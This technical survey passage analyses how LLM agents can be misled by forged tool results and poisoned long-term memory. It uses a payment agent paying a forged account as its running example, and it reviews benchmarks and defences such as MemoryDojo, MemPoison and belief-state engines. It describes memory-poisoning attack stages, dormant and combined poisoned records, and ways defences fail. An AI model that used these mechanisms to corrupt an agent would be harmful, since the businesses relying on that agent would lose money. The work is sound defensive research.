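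The total grows at most linearly, but this follows directly from capping each step at 1. The real result concerns how far the total can stray above its average. It rests on a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value. Here, the martingale is the running forecast of the final total. Fan and colleagues assume that a response's influence on later steps shrinks by a factor β < 1 per step, so one new response can move the forecast by at most 1 + C. For a chain without branches, C = α / (1 − β), where α caps the influence before it starts to fade. Then, with probability at least 1 − η:

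D(T) < E[D(T)] + (1 + C) × √(2T × ln(1/η))

The excess grows with the square root of the chain's length, so errors do not compound. However, the constants are too large for the bound to be useful on short chains. With β = 0.7, the value in the main experiments, and α at its maximum of 1, the allowance for η = 0.05 is about 34 after ten calls, when the total cannot exceed 10. The allowance falls below T, the largest possible total, only after about 113 calls.

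The experiments included no attacker. Two small open models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, used tools that returned fixed answers from a cache. Total distortion after ten calls averaged 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, or roughly 0.5 per call, and the rate stayed about the same in chains of up to 60 calls. In the shorter conference version, Fan and colleagues state the conclusion only for "random errors".

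The theorem limits deviations from the average, but an attacker can raise the average itself. The assumption that influence fades may also fail, because a forged account number matters as much when the agent pays as when it first read the email. Fan and colleagues recommend returning to an authoritative source about every nine steps, but if the attacker controls that source, the agent will reread the forgery.

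Total distortion is also a poor measure of harm here. A response with one wrong digit in an account number could score almost as high as a perfect response on similarity of meaning and still cost the company the whole payment.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared random noise with a trained attacker on simulated robots, with the same limit on how much each could change the observations. They found that the effects can differ greatly. The robots had learned to move forward with a standard algorithm and no special defence.

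| Robot | No noise | Random noise | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5687 | 5261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | −660 |

Random noise reduced the Ant's average reward by about 7%, while the trained attacker made it move backwards. A test with random tool failures can therefore make an agent look much safer than it would be against an attacker who chooses the failures.

### Adversarial belief divergence

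The distance between what an agent believes and what it should believe would be a more direct measure of deception. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes one under the name "adversarial belief divergence". It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(b_true ‖ b_adv) = Σₛ b_true(s) × ln(b_true(s) / b_adv(s))

b_adv is the agent's belief after the attack. The survey defines an attack by a divergence "much greater than 0" and states that the action that looks best to the agent then differs from the one that is actually best.

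In the invoice example, this implication can fail in both directions. Take 0.32 as the correct belief and 0.83 as the belief of an agent that trusts the inbox. The divergence is 0.66, yet phoning the supplier is the best action under both beliefs. If the agent could not phone, the same gap would matter, because the agent would pay the new account at 0.83 and the old one at 0.32. Even beliefs of 0.49 and 0.51 would then lead to different payments, although their divergence is only 0.0008. The error matters only if it crosses a point where the best action changes, and that depends on the rewards.

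The meaning of b_true is also unclear. The survey calls it the true distribution over environmental states. If that means the actual state, b_true puts probability 1 on "not changed" when the supplier has not moved, and the divergence is 1.79. An honest clerk's mistaken email would produce the same number, so the measure could not distinguish an attack from an honest mistake. It is more useful to read b_true as the belief a correct update would give after accounting for the corruption rate, though this requires knowing ε and ν.

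The survey defines the divergence but gives no measured value for it. The experiments above don't measure it either. Zhang and colleagues record rewards, Liu and colleagues count unsafe replies, and Fan and colleagues score responses against reference facts. In the invoice example, the divergence is easy to calculate because both beliefs come from known formulas. To calculate it for a deployed agent, someone would first have to decide what counts as the agent's belief and then extract that belief.

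## Modelling memory that carries corruption forward

In the model so far, an attacker can affect a session only through a source the agent reads during that session. Long-term memory removes this limit, which is how the payment agent's note from March could lead to a wrong payment in April.

### The write and retrieval operators

*MemoryDojo* treats a run as a series of sessions. Session t, or τₜ, contains the user's request xₜ, the agent's actions, the resulting observations and the final response. Two operators connect one session to the next:

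Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t, and M₀ is empty. The write operator U turns the old memory and the finished session into new memory. It may extract facts, merge entries or rewrite them. The retrieval operator ρ selects text cₜ that seems relevant to the next request, and the agent's program adds it to the context before the model starts.

Both operators fit into the payment agent's tuple, where the saved notes n are part of the hidden state. U belongs to the transition rule T because it changes n, and ρ belongs to the observation kernel Z because it determines what the agent sees of n. A payment can no longer end the process, because the notes must carry over to the next session.

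The attacker in *MemoryDojo* adds text to one tool result in one session and does nothing more. That result is part of τₜ, so U can carry a version of it into memory, and ρ can return it in any later session. This can happen even if no later tool result is tampered with and retrieval correctly returns what memory contains.

Corruption can therefore build up. Suppose each session has an independent 0.1 chance of exposing the agent to a forged email, and the agent saves notes from 60% of such emails. Without memory, each session's chance of corruption stays at 0.1. With a memory that never deletes anything, the chance that it contains at least one note from a forged email after ten sessions is 1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46. The inbox's corruption rate therefore should not be used for the notes.

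### Writing, retrieval and use

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines success at each of the three stages an attack through memory has to pass. Writing succeeds if the meaning the attacker needs survives in memory, even if the wording changes. Retrieval succeeds if a later request retrieves a memory derived from the attacker's text. Use succeeds if that memory visibly changes the agent's behaviour in the attacker's favour.

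Suppose the payment agent saves a forged notice with probability 0.6. Once the note is in memory, a later session retrieves it with probability 0.5, and after retrieval the agent acts on it with probability 0.7. The chance of a wrong payment in one later session is:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

Over five later sessions, the calculation has to treat writing separately, because it happens only once. If the note is in memory, each session has a 0.35 chance of a wrong payment. If the sessions are independent given the write, the chance of at least one wrong payment is:

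0.6 × (1 − 0.65⁵) = 0.53

Treating the sessions as five independent attempts, each with a 0.21 chance, would give a risk of 0.69. That is too high, because if the note isn't saved, all five sessions are safe. For the same reason, the risk can't exceed 0.6, however many sessions there are.

Each probability must be conditional on the stage before it. Zang and colleagues tested four published attacks on four memory systems and found that the stages interfere with one another. Text adapted to be easy to retrieve survived the writing stage 47.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the original text. Retrieval succeeded 93.1% of the time when the team put the attack text straight into memory, but 77.9% of the time after the memory system had processed it. Multiplying the best rates from separate experiments would therefore overstate the risk.

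### What MemoryDojo measured

The benchmark has 155 runs of 3 to 60 sessions each, built from tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The table shows the 93 runs that stay within one of these areas. The agent used GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, and encountered the attack text once, in the first session.

| Memory system | Written | Retrieved, per later session | Acted on, if retrieved | Acted on, per later session | Runs affected at least once |
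|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta (memory in tiers) | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora (facts linked to past sessions) | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

The retrieval column counts all runs, including those where writing failed, so multiplying it by the next column gives the per-session rate. Mem0 and Graphiti have almost the same rate for different reasons. Mem0 extracts facts from each session and often leaves the attack text out. Graphiti almost always stores the attack text, but its search returns short facts about relations between entities. In one banking run, the store contained the attack text word for word, but the search results omitted it.

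These results also allow a test of the independence assumption. If sessions were independent given the write, Letta's 15.3% rate would produce at least one success in about 64% of runs, given the benchmark's mix of run lengths, but the actual figure was 16.7%. For A-MEM, the same calculation gives about 75%, against an actual 45.7%. Successes therefore cluster in a minority of runs. One likely reason is that Letta supplies a block of core memory in every session, so a false entry there reappears each time. Pooling easy and hard attack targets from different areas would also produce some clustering.

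The payment agent's figure of 0.53 is therefore probably too high. If retrieval either always or never returned a given note, the five-session risk would fall to 0.30. The expected number of wrong payments would still be 5 × 0.21 = 1.05, but fewer companies would be affected and each would lose more.

The three probabilities are not constant either. A second set of attack texts, tuned to each memory system, tripled Letta's per-session rate to 46.3%. Most of the increase came from use after retrieval, which rose from 23.6% to 64.1%, while retrieval itself rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%. Competition from other memories reduces retrieval. In runs that mixed all four areas, Letta retrieved the attack in 55.7% of later sessions. When the same runs started with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation already in memory, this fell to 7.9%, and no attack succeeded. The earlier conversations protected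 Memora less, and 45.2% of its runs were still affected at least once.

### How a summary loses its source

Suppose that in March the payment agent allows for a corrupted inbox, with ε = 0.1, so the forged email raises its belief in a new account only to 0.32. The memory system then summarises the session as "supplier changed account". In April, the agent retrieves this note, which doesn't mention the email, and treats it as something it already knows. It applies the error rates of an honest source, 0.95 and 0.01, and its belief rises to 0.83.

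The agent has received no new evidence about the supplier, because a summary of an email can lose evidence but cannot add any. If the memory system writes such a note 60% of the time when the email is present, the note has probability 0.6 × 0.955 = 0.573 after a real change and 0.6 × 0.109 = 0.065 without one. The ratio is still 8.8, so the correct belief is still 0.32.

With the rewards given earlier, the agent should still phone the supplier unless its belief exceeds about 0.997. A second note can raise its belief above that threshold. Suppose that in April an employee asks only for a list of supplier details. The agent copies the new account number from its note into the list, and the memory system saves a note of this session too. When an invoice arrives in May, the agent finds two notes that agree. If it treats them as independent and honest, its belief is 0.998, so it pays without phoning.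 But both notes come from the same forged email, so the second adds no evidence and the correct belief is still 0.32.

*MemoryDojo* calls this spread into new entries "propagation", to distinguish it from the persistence of the original ones. Its program leaves retrieved text out of the record it passes to U, but the agent can reintroduce that text through its own actions and answers. With the untuned attack texts, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one of these new entries, so deleting the original note would not have cleaned those memories.

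The model gives a reason to store provenance with each note, for example "according to an email received on 4 March". The agent could then apply the inbox's corruption rate to the note and see when two notes share an origin. Copies of a note would need to inherit its label. Retrieving the full source text is riskier. In one *MemoryDojo* example, Memora's search found only harmless facts, but a link from one of them pulled the original poisoned session into the context.

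Summaries can also weaken an attack. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared three memory formats and found that unedited chunks of text were the most vulnerable. Summarised notes weakened some of the attacks, and a store of separate facts resisted the attacks best. But a false account number is a short fact, so it is likely to survive summarising better than a long set of instructions.

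### Records that look harmless when saved

*MemPoison* contains 1,227 hand-checked cases at three levels. At the first level, one record is harmful on its own. At the second, several plausible records are harmful only in combination. For example, one note says that a supplier has two accounts, and a later note gives the number of the second account. At the third, a record has no effect until a particular kind of request makes it relevant.

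Gao and colleagues tested ten models. With no poison in memory, the models answered correctly 94.4% of the time on average. With poison and no defence, they gave the attacker's answer 62.6% of the time. The table shows this rate by level for some of the defences.

| Defence | Single record | Combined records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
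| Language model judges each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Reliability weighting at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The operators help explain the pattern. A check inside U has access to one new record at a time, but not to the other records ρ will return with it or to the next request. For combined records, the retrieval probability is the chance that ρ returns every necessary piece. If an attack needs three notes and each has an independent 0.5 chance of retrieval, that chance is 0.125. Removing any one piece can break the attack, which may be why reliability weighting works well at the second level and hardly at all at the others. For dormant records, the probability of use depends on xₜ and can be close to zero for most requests but high for the one the attacker is targeting.

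To find out where attacks stopped, Gao and colleagues tracked each one through the memory system and reran the request with the poison removed from retrieval. Under defences that act when memory is written, 38.6% of the combined attacks got into memory but failed because retrieval did not return all the pieces. When retrieval did return all the pieces, 83.6% of the combined attacks affected the answer. Dormant records got through and caused harm in 47.2% of cases, compared with 25.8% for single records.

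Despite its low figures, the consistency check may block genuine updates. A genuine notice of a new account contradicts the account on file just as a forged one does, so a strict check would reject both. The benchmark's clean runs leave out the poisoned record instead of replacing it with a true update of the same kind. Accuracy on those runs stayed at 93.7% with the check in place, but this is little evidence of how many genuine updates the check would block.

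### False data read now and false data remembered

An agent can act on false data when it first reads them, or later, through a memory derived from them. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDrift*, tried to separate these two routes. They replayed 23-step financial-advice dialogues for 10 users to agents built on seven models. Each agent went through every dialogue twice, once with accurate tool results and once with corrupted ones, including risk scores that made speculative shares look safe. Every step started with a fresh context, so only a small memory carried information from one step to the next.

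With corrupted data, the agents recommended something too risky for the user in 65% to 93% of steps, depending on the model. With clean data, they already did so in 46% to 78% of steps, partly because they had only ten stocks to choose from. The corruption therefore accounts for only part of the 65% to 93%.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Wu and colleagues also corrupted each route on its own. False data alone led to unsuitable recommendations in 94.8% of steps, about the same as the 92.6% with both routes corrupted. Drift, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the recommendations differ from those in the clean run, was 0.384 with both, 0.314 with false data alone and 0.186 with corrupted memory alone. The last figure may be mostly noise, because two clean runs of the same model differed by 0.174 to 0.230 for models accessed through an outside service, as Claude was.

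The comparison across all seven models is less direct. It uses steps where the clean and corrupted runs happened to have identical memories, so any difference in the recommendations cannot have come from a difference in memory at that step. Wu and colleagues caution that such steps may be unusual, and describe the result as a diagnostic, not proof of cause.

Differences between the experiments may explain why these results seem to conflict with *MemoryDojo*, where one false observation changed behaviour many sessions later. In *AgentDrift*, the tools returned new false data at every step, so corrupted memory could add little to the effect of that data. The memory also had only four fields, for the user's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent recommendations. The agent filled the first three from fixed lists, so it had nowhere to write that a particular share was safe. The model's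 writing probability for that claim was therefore close to zero. The payment agent keeps notes in free text, which can easily hold a false account number.

Wu and colleagues conclude that checking tool results as they arrive is worth more than auditing memory. This is good advice for the payment agent too, but if the check misses the forged email in March, the only trace of it by May is in memory.

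### Testing a memory defence

Under the three-stage model, a defence at writing should reduce long-term risk more than an equally strong one at retrieval, because a retrieval defence has to work again in every session. In a single session, halving either the writing or the retrieval probability halves the payment agent's risk, from 0.21 to 0.105. Over five sessions, halving the writing probability reduces the risk from 0.53 to 0.27, while halving the retrieval probability reduces it only to 0.37.

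*Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) proposes a system that mainly changes how memories are retrieved. It arranges memories in a tree of tasks and actions and gives each one a retention score between 0 and 1. The memory of a successful action starts at 0.75 and that of a failed one at 0.30. When a language model considers a memory for the context but doesn't choose it, the score falls, and it falls faster with each consecutive miss. Choosing the memory resets the count of misses. The system stops considering branches with low scores.

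The model gives little reason to expect this to stop the forged notice. A search of the inbox succeeds whether the email it finds is genuine or forged, so both would start at 0.75. Because the score has the same distribution in either case, it is not evidence about the supplier's account. Decay would not help much either, because a note about the supplier's account is relevant to every invoice the supplier sends, and the system would keep choosing it.

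Dao and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures usefulness, not truth. In their worked example, an unofficial web page with a false list of a paper's authors scores 0.75, the same as the official source. The system then depends on the language model preferring the official source, or on a separate rule that marks the false page as out of date.

Their test nevertheless shows a large improvement. It used 100 scenarios with 1,118 memories, 409 of them poisoned. The full system reduced the share of critical reasoning steps that the poison compromised from 99.5% with a plain history to 41.9%. Without the retention scores, the tree still reduced it to 63.1%, so well over half of the improvement came from other parts of the system.

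The scores did account for the rest, which looks like evidence against the prediction. But the other poisoned memory in the worked example comes from an action marked as a failure, so it starts with a low score. If many of the 409 were like this, the scores worked for a reason that does not apply to a forged email in a working inbox.

The test also provides little evidence about how a real model would respond to poison in its context. Dao and colleagues report an average latency of 0.08 milliseconds for the full system, far too short for a call to a language model, so the test probably simulated the agent's choices. If so, it measured only how often poison reached the context. The main experiments also built a new tree for each question, so they did not test memory that carries over between conversations.

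In *MIND*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) instead try to recognise poisoned memories directly. After a language model reads each retrieved memory, their filter examines the model's internal state and removes the memory if that state seems to have moved away from the user's original request. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the filter reduced the average attack rate from 46.7% to 19.6% at retrieval and from 72.8% to 33.9% at the reasoning stage.

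These rates cannot be multiplied like those in the payment example. For DeepSeek-V4 without a defence, the end-to-end rate was 60.2% and the retrieval rate was 52.3%, which would be impossible if every success required retrieval. The end-to-end figure probably includes ordinary wrong answers.

A false account number would be harder for this filter to detect than an instruction to do something else. An agent that pays the wrong account because of a false note is still trying to pay the supplier, so its internal state may not shift away from the request.

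## Choosing what stands for the agent's belief

A false account number does its harm through what the agent comes to believe, but the standard agent loop has no component called a belief. Whoever builds or analyses the agent has to decide what plays that part. There are three main options:

- **The context itself.** The agent acts on its transcript, as most deployed agents do. This assumes that the language model can work out from the text, afresh at every step, what the evidence supports.
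- **A written summary.** The model keeps a short description of the situation, revises it after each observation and acts on it. This assumes that the summary keeps everything relevant and that the model revises it sensibly.
- **A computed belief.** A separate program applies Bayes' rule and gives the model a list of probabilities. This assumes that someone can supply T and Z, that the program can represent the possible states, and that something can turn each email into one of the model's observations.

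### Same evidence, different text

Chattopadhayay and Halder built the Belief-State Engine, which computes the belief outside the model, because they think the context is a poor substitute. They write the policy of a language-model agent as:

π(a | h) = Pr(ψ(y) = a), with y drawn from q(· | φ(h))

Here φ turns the history h into text, q is the model's probability distribution over replies, and ψ maps the reply y to an action. The action depends on the text φ(h), which can differ between two histories that support the same belief.

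Suppose the payment agent finds the notice of a new account both in the inbox and on the supplier's portal. If separate attackers might control the two sources, its belief should be 0.80 whichever it checks first, because multiplying the same likelihoods in either order gives the same product. But the two orders produce different prompts, so the model might phone the supplier after one and pay after the other.

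A policy is "belief-measurable" if it gives the same action probabilities after any two histories with the same belief. There is always an optimal policy with this property, so requiring it does not, in principle, lower the best achievable expected reward. The argument shows that a language model can lack this property. How often this changes an agent's actions is an empirical question.

### Four axioms and a theorem

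Let x(h) be whatever the agent keeps after history h. Chattopadhayay and Halder propose four axioms for an agent that handles beliefs consistently:

1. **Recursive updating.** A fixed rule F computes the new x from the old x, the last action and the new observation, without going back to the history.
2. **Predictive sufficiency.** If x(h) = x(h′), the two histories give the same probabilities for the hidden state and for the next observation after any action.
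3. **Probabilistic form.** x(h) is a probability distribution over hidden states.
4. **Belief-measurable policy.** The action probabilities depend on the history only through x(h).

The Bayesian belief satisfies the first three conditions. Any x that satisfies the first two determines the Bayesian belief, so it contains at least as much information.

The raw history seems to satisfy the first axiom, although the paper claims it doesn't. Appending the latest action and observation to a list is a fixed rule that works for a list of any length. A complete transcript therefore satisfies every axiom except the third. It loses no information, but it lets the policy react to details irrelevant to the hidden state. A context that the agent's program has cut or summarised can also fail the second axiom.

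The soundness theorem concerns a language model that chooses actions from the exact Bayesian belief and nothing else. The pair then satisfies all four axioms, and beliefs and actions form a Markov chain:

Pr(b′, a′ | b, a) = Σₒ 1[b′ = F(b, a, o)] × Pr(o | b, a) × π(a′ | b′)

The term 1[…] equals 1 when observation o updates b to b′, and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected return equals the value of the same policy in the Markov decision process over beliefs.

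The guarantee holds only if the model never sees the raw history, so the engine makes a new call to the model at each step with only the current probabilities and a fixed description of the task. If the prompt also included the transcript, the model could again respond to its wording and order.

The theorem is weaker than the word "soundness" suggests. An agent that always pays the new account, whatever the probabilities, satisfies all four axioms. The paper's abstract refers to inheriting optimality guarantees, but Chattopadhayay and Halder later acknowledge that the theorem does not make the model's choices optimal. The theorem separates how well the agent tracks the evidence from how well it acts on a given belief.

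### The Tiger problem

The first test of the engine was a standard small POMDP, which *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to work by Cassandra and colleagues in 1994. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can open either door or listen, and listening correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other door gives 10, and listening gives −1.

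The belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.85 after one growl from the left. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97, while one from the right brings it back to 0.5. The belief depends only on the difference between the number of growls from the left and the number from the right. The sequences left-left-right, right-left-left and a single left all give 0.85, so this problem is convenient for testing sensitivity to order.

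*Convex Is Back* (2025) derives a simple threshold by comparing immediate rewards. If p is the probability that the tiger is behind a door, opening that door beats listening when:

−100p + 10(1 − p) > −1

This holds when p is below 0.1. After one growl, the other door has a 0.15 chance of hiding the tiger, and opening it is worth −6.5 on average. After two growls from the same side, the chance falls to 0.03, and opening is worth about 6.7. An agent following this rule listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other.

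### What the engine's tests found

The second task was an attack graph, a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, which gives 2⁶ = 64 hidden states. Scanning a machine gives an unreliable reading and a reward of −0.5. A successful break-in gives a reward of 20, and a failed one gives −5.

Chattopadhayay and Halder's abstract reports a comparison with six baselines, but their results section states that they could afford to run only two, using GPT-4o and 40 episodes per task.

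| Method | Tiger: correct door | Tiger: mean return (95% interval) | Attack graph: mean return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-State Engine | 38 of 40 | 3.06 (−4.41 to 8.24) | −2.80 (−16.0 to 10.7) |
| Latest observation only | 32 of 40 | −12.00 (−25.75 to 1.75) | −5.40 (−17.4 to 7.0) |
| Belief written by the model | 32 of 40 | −12.00 (−25.75 to 1.75) | 7.87 (−5.2 to 21.1) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Not run | Not run | Not run |
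| ReAct | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| QMDP (planner without a language model) | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| POMCP (planner without a language model) | Not run | Not run | Not run |

On Tiger, both baselines opened a door immediately, based on the one reading they received at the start. With the engine, GPT-4o listened 1.45 more times on average. Waiting until one side has two more readings than the other would take an average of 1.7 readings after the first, find the right door 97% of the time and earn about 4.5 after discounting. GPT-4o therefore acted almost correctly once it had the right probabilities.

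The comparison is weaker evidence that the belief has to be computed. The prompts for the two baselines name the Tiger problem but omit the sensor's 85% accuracy, which the engine's probabilities already take into account. Some of the advantage may therefore come from knowing the error rate rather than from computing the belief.

The probabilities recorded for the agent's written belief were 50–50 throughout, either because the model wrote that or because the scoring program could not read its answer and entered 50–50 by default. Yet the agent chose the right door 80% of the time, so it must have acted on the growl rather than on the recorded belief.

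The results are also unstable. In a separate run of 25 episodes, the standard engine found the right door 84% of the time instead of 95%, with a mean return of −9.23. According to the paper's text, the engine's interval on Tiger excludes zero, but the interval in its table includes zero. On the attack graph, the three intervals overlap heavily, and the written belief had the highest average.

An ablation removes one component to see what it contributes. Three of the ten planned ablations ran:

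| Version of the engine | Tiger: correct door | Attack graph: machines compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 of 25 | 47.3% |
| No correction step | 1 of 25 | 26.7% |
| No prediction step | 23 of 25 | 44.0% |
| More random sampling (temperature 1.0) | 21 of 25 | 46.7% |

Without the correction step, the belief in Tiger stayed at 0.5 and the agent usually listened until time ran out. Removing the prediction step could reveal little, because listening does not move the tiger and the attack-graph software never changed the state. Seven ablations did not run, including the one that mattered most for the theorem, which was adding recent history to the prompt.

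The attack-graph prompts did not quite meet the theorem's condition either. According to the published templates, they included the number of steps left and any machines already compromised, as well as the probabilities. The observation kernel was also faulty because it treated the observation after every attempt as a coin flip. A failed break-in is evidence that a machine is secure, but the filter could not use that evidence.

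### Beliefs written by the model

Written beliefs do not require T or Z. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that produces its next action and an updated belief in a single reply. The paper notes that this only resembles Bayesian updating, since it uses no likelihood or formal posterior. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains two models together, one to maintain a list of short claims with probabilities in words or numbers, and the other to act on the list.

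In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) represent the agent's belief as the user's request, a phrase describing the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available and a few saved observations. The belief contains no probabilities. At each step the model decides whether to save the last observation, updates the stage, then chooses an action. They trained the model on successful runs, using another language model to label which actions advanced the task and which observations mattered later.

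The agent completed 81.0% of tasks in eight environments from AgentGym, a collection of simulated tasks. The best earlier system, ATLAS, completed 65.4% after training on the same collection of runs. The new agent averaged 9.5 steps, compared with 13.0 for another system, AgentEvol. It did worse than ATLAS on the tasks most like looking things up in an inbox, scoring 35% against 60% with the weather tools and 75% against 90% with the film tools.

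Most of the gain may not come from the belief. Jiang and colleagues separated the steps of their method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text:

| Training method | Kept by the agent | Tasks completed | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions from successful runs | Full history | 48.5% | 1.67 million |
| Only actions that advance the task | Full history | 80.5% | 1.39 million |
| Other actions replaced by useful ones | Full history | 84.5% | 1.02 million |
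| Same as above | Written belief | 90.0% | 0.50 million |

Better training examples account for 36 of the 41.5 percentage points, and the written belief accounts for the other 5.5. The written belief also halved the amount of text the model had to read.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, apply the idea to long-term memory. Most memory systems store one conclusion, such as "supplier changed account". Theirs stores several candidates for each fact, each with a confidence p. When a new observation supports a candidate, the confidence rises by a "noisy-OR" rule:

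p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

A language model judges the strength of the evidence, Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A new candidate starts with p between 0.7 and 0.9. If the observation supports a competing candidate instead, p drops to 0.25. Liao and colleagues state that these are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities, and the scores for rival candidates need not sum to 1.

On ALFWorld, the agent completed 59.9% of tasks using half of the available memories, compared with 54.0% for the best rival system. Keeping only the most likely candidate reduced this to 28.7%. Keeping every candidate but hiding the confidences reduced it only to 51.8%, so the alternatives mattered more than the confidences. The confidences mattered more on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, than they did on ALFWorld. The LoCoMo score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 42.4 to 28.5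 without confidences and to 22.6 with a single candidate.

### Getting the kernel for a computed belief

Computing a belief requires T and Z, which nobody has written down for most real tasks. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) has a language model write them as code, then improves the code using recorded runs that include the true hidden states. Pinductor, the system in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), does not need the hidden states and starts from ten example runs and a description of the task.

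Both systems update the belief with a particle filter, which represents it as a collection of guesses about the state. The program moves each guess forward using T and compares the predicted observation with the actual one. The earlier system requires an exact match, while Pinductor gives more weight to guesses whose predictions are closer. This calculation doesn't use the language model's reading of the history.

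Pinductor did about as well as the earlier method on five small navigation tasks. It did worse on a block-stacking task, winning 60% of episodes, while the method with access to hidden states won all of them. Six and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the example runs, which did not determine how the gripper behaves at the end of the row. The code is also unpredictable. When they sent the same request 50 times, only 36% of the replies contained an exactly correct model of that task.

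Learning Z from examples is even harder with an attacker, because runs from an uncorrupted inbox contain no information about ε or ν, just as Pinductor's examples contained none about the edge of the row. Pinductor also requires a person to specify which observations count as "close". Two account numbers on an invoice that differ by one digit are close as text but could belong to different people.

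### The three choices under corruption

An agent that acts directly on its context keeps all the evidence, including clues such as an odd sender address, but it also keeps every injected instruction. An attacker can exploit the model's sensitivity to wording by choosing, from forged emails that provide equally strong evidence, the one most likely to produce a payment. This choice gains the attacker nothing against a belief-measurable policy, because all those emails lead to the same action probabilities. This is perhaps the best security argument for the fourth axiom.

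An exact filter loses that protection if its kernel is wrong. With the honest kernel, it applies Bayes' rule correctly but still reaches 0.83 after the forged email, instead of 0.32. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong. Their engine flags any observation to which the model assigns zero probability, but it would not flag a forged notice that looks like a genuine one. The language model cannot detect the forgery either, because it receives only the probabilities.

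The filter also depends on whatever turns text into an observation. In Tiger the growl arrives as one of two labels, but in the invoice example something has to read the inbox and decide whether a message reports a new account. Suppose this reader gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, even with no attacker. It then outputs a report with probability 0.905 if the account has changed and 0.059 if it hasn't, so the belief after a report should be 0.45 instead of 0.83. If the reader is a language model, an injected instruction can raise its error rate, and Z has to account for that too. Restricting the reader's output to a fixed list of labels at least prevents the instruction itself from reaching the model that chooses actions.

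To make a payment, the program also needs the actual account number, which it has to copy from the email. The relevant probability is therefore 0.28, the chance that this number belongs to the supplier.

False text can enter a written belief just as it can enter any other part of the context. *PABU*'s format keeps the user's request fixed, which helps, but the available actions come from the observation text and the model decides which stage the task has reached. An email claiming that the finance team has already verified the account could lead the model to mark the task "ready to pay". If the agent saves the account number and discards the rest of the email, it cannot re-examine the claim later. A written record of how suspicious each source looks would have the same weakness.

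The invoice example shows what corruption could do to *Belief Memory*'s confidences. Suppose the old account starts at 0.90 and a language model rates each email's evidence at 0.8. One forged notice adds the new account at 0.80 and cuts the old one to 0.25. A second copy raises the new account to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and a third raises it to the limit of 0.99. If all three came from the same hijacked inbox, the correct belief would still be 0.32. The noisy-OR rule doesn't account for how likely the email would be if the claim were false, so even worthless evidence raises the confidence. Rating the email as weak would help only a little, because even a rating of 0.1 would add the new account at 0.70.

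Order matters too. Suppose the agent receives one forged notice and one genuine reminder to use the old account:

| Order of emails | Confidence in old account | Confidence in new account |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder, then forged notice | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Forged notice, then reminder | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The agent believes the latest email. This makes sense if the supplier might have changed accounts between the two messages, but it also lets an attacker determine what the agent believes by sending the last email.

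Liao and colleagues tested recovery from false memories. They found 102 badly wrong entries in the ALFWorld memory and updated each over ten steps with a mixture of correct and misleading observations. The correct conclusion overtook the false one nearly twice as often as in a memory that stored single conclusions. But the wrong entries were ordinary errors already in the memory, and the test included correct evidence, which an attacker who controls the inbox can withhold.

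For the payment agent, a reasonable compromise is to compute a belief only about the few facts that determine whether a payment is safe, such as whose account it is and who controls the inbox. The model can work from its context for everything else, as long as the program itself applies the threshold for paying. The soundness theorem would no longer cover the whole agent, but a persuasive email could not change the threshold.

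### Tests for a belief state

**Reorder the history.** The tester finds two histories with the same computed belief, samples the agent's action many times after each and compares the results. Chattopadhayay and Halder use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where π₁ and π₂ are the two sets of action probabilities, m is their average and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(π₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(π₂ ‖ m)

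The score is 0 if the action probabilities are identical after both histories and ln 2, about 0.69, if the agent never chooses the same action after both. A belief-measurable policy should score 0 apart from sampling noise. The test is fair only if the order of the emails carries no information, which rules out cases where the account could have changed between emails.

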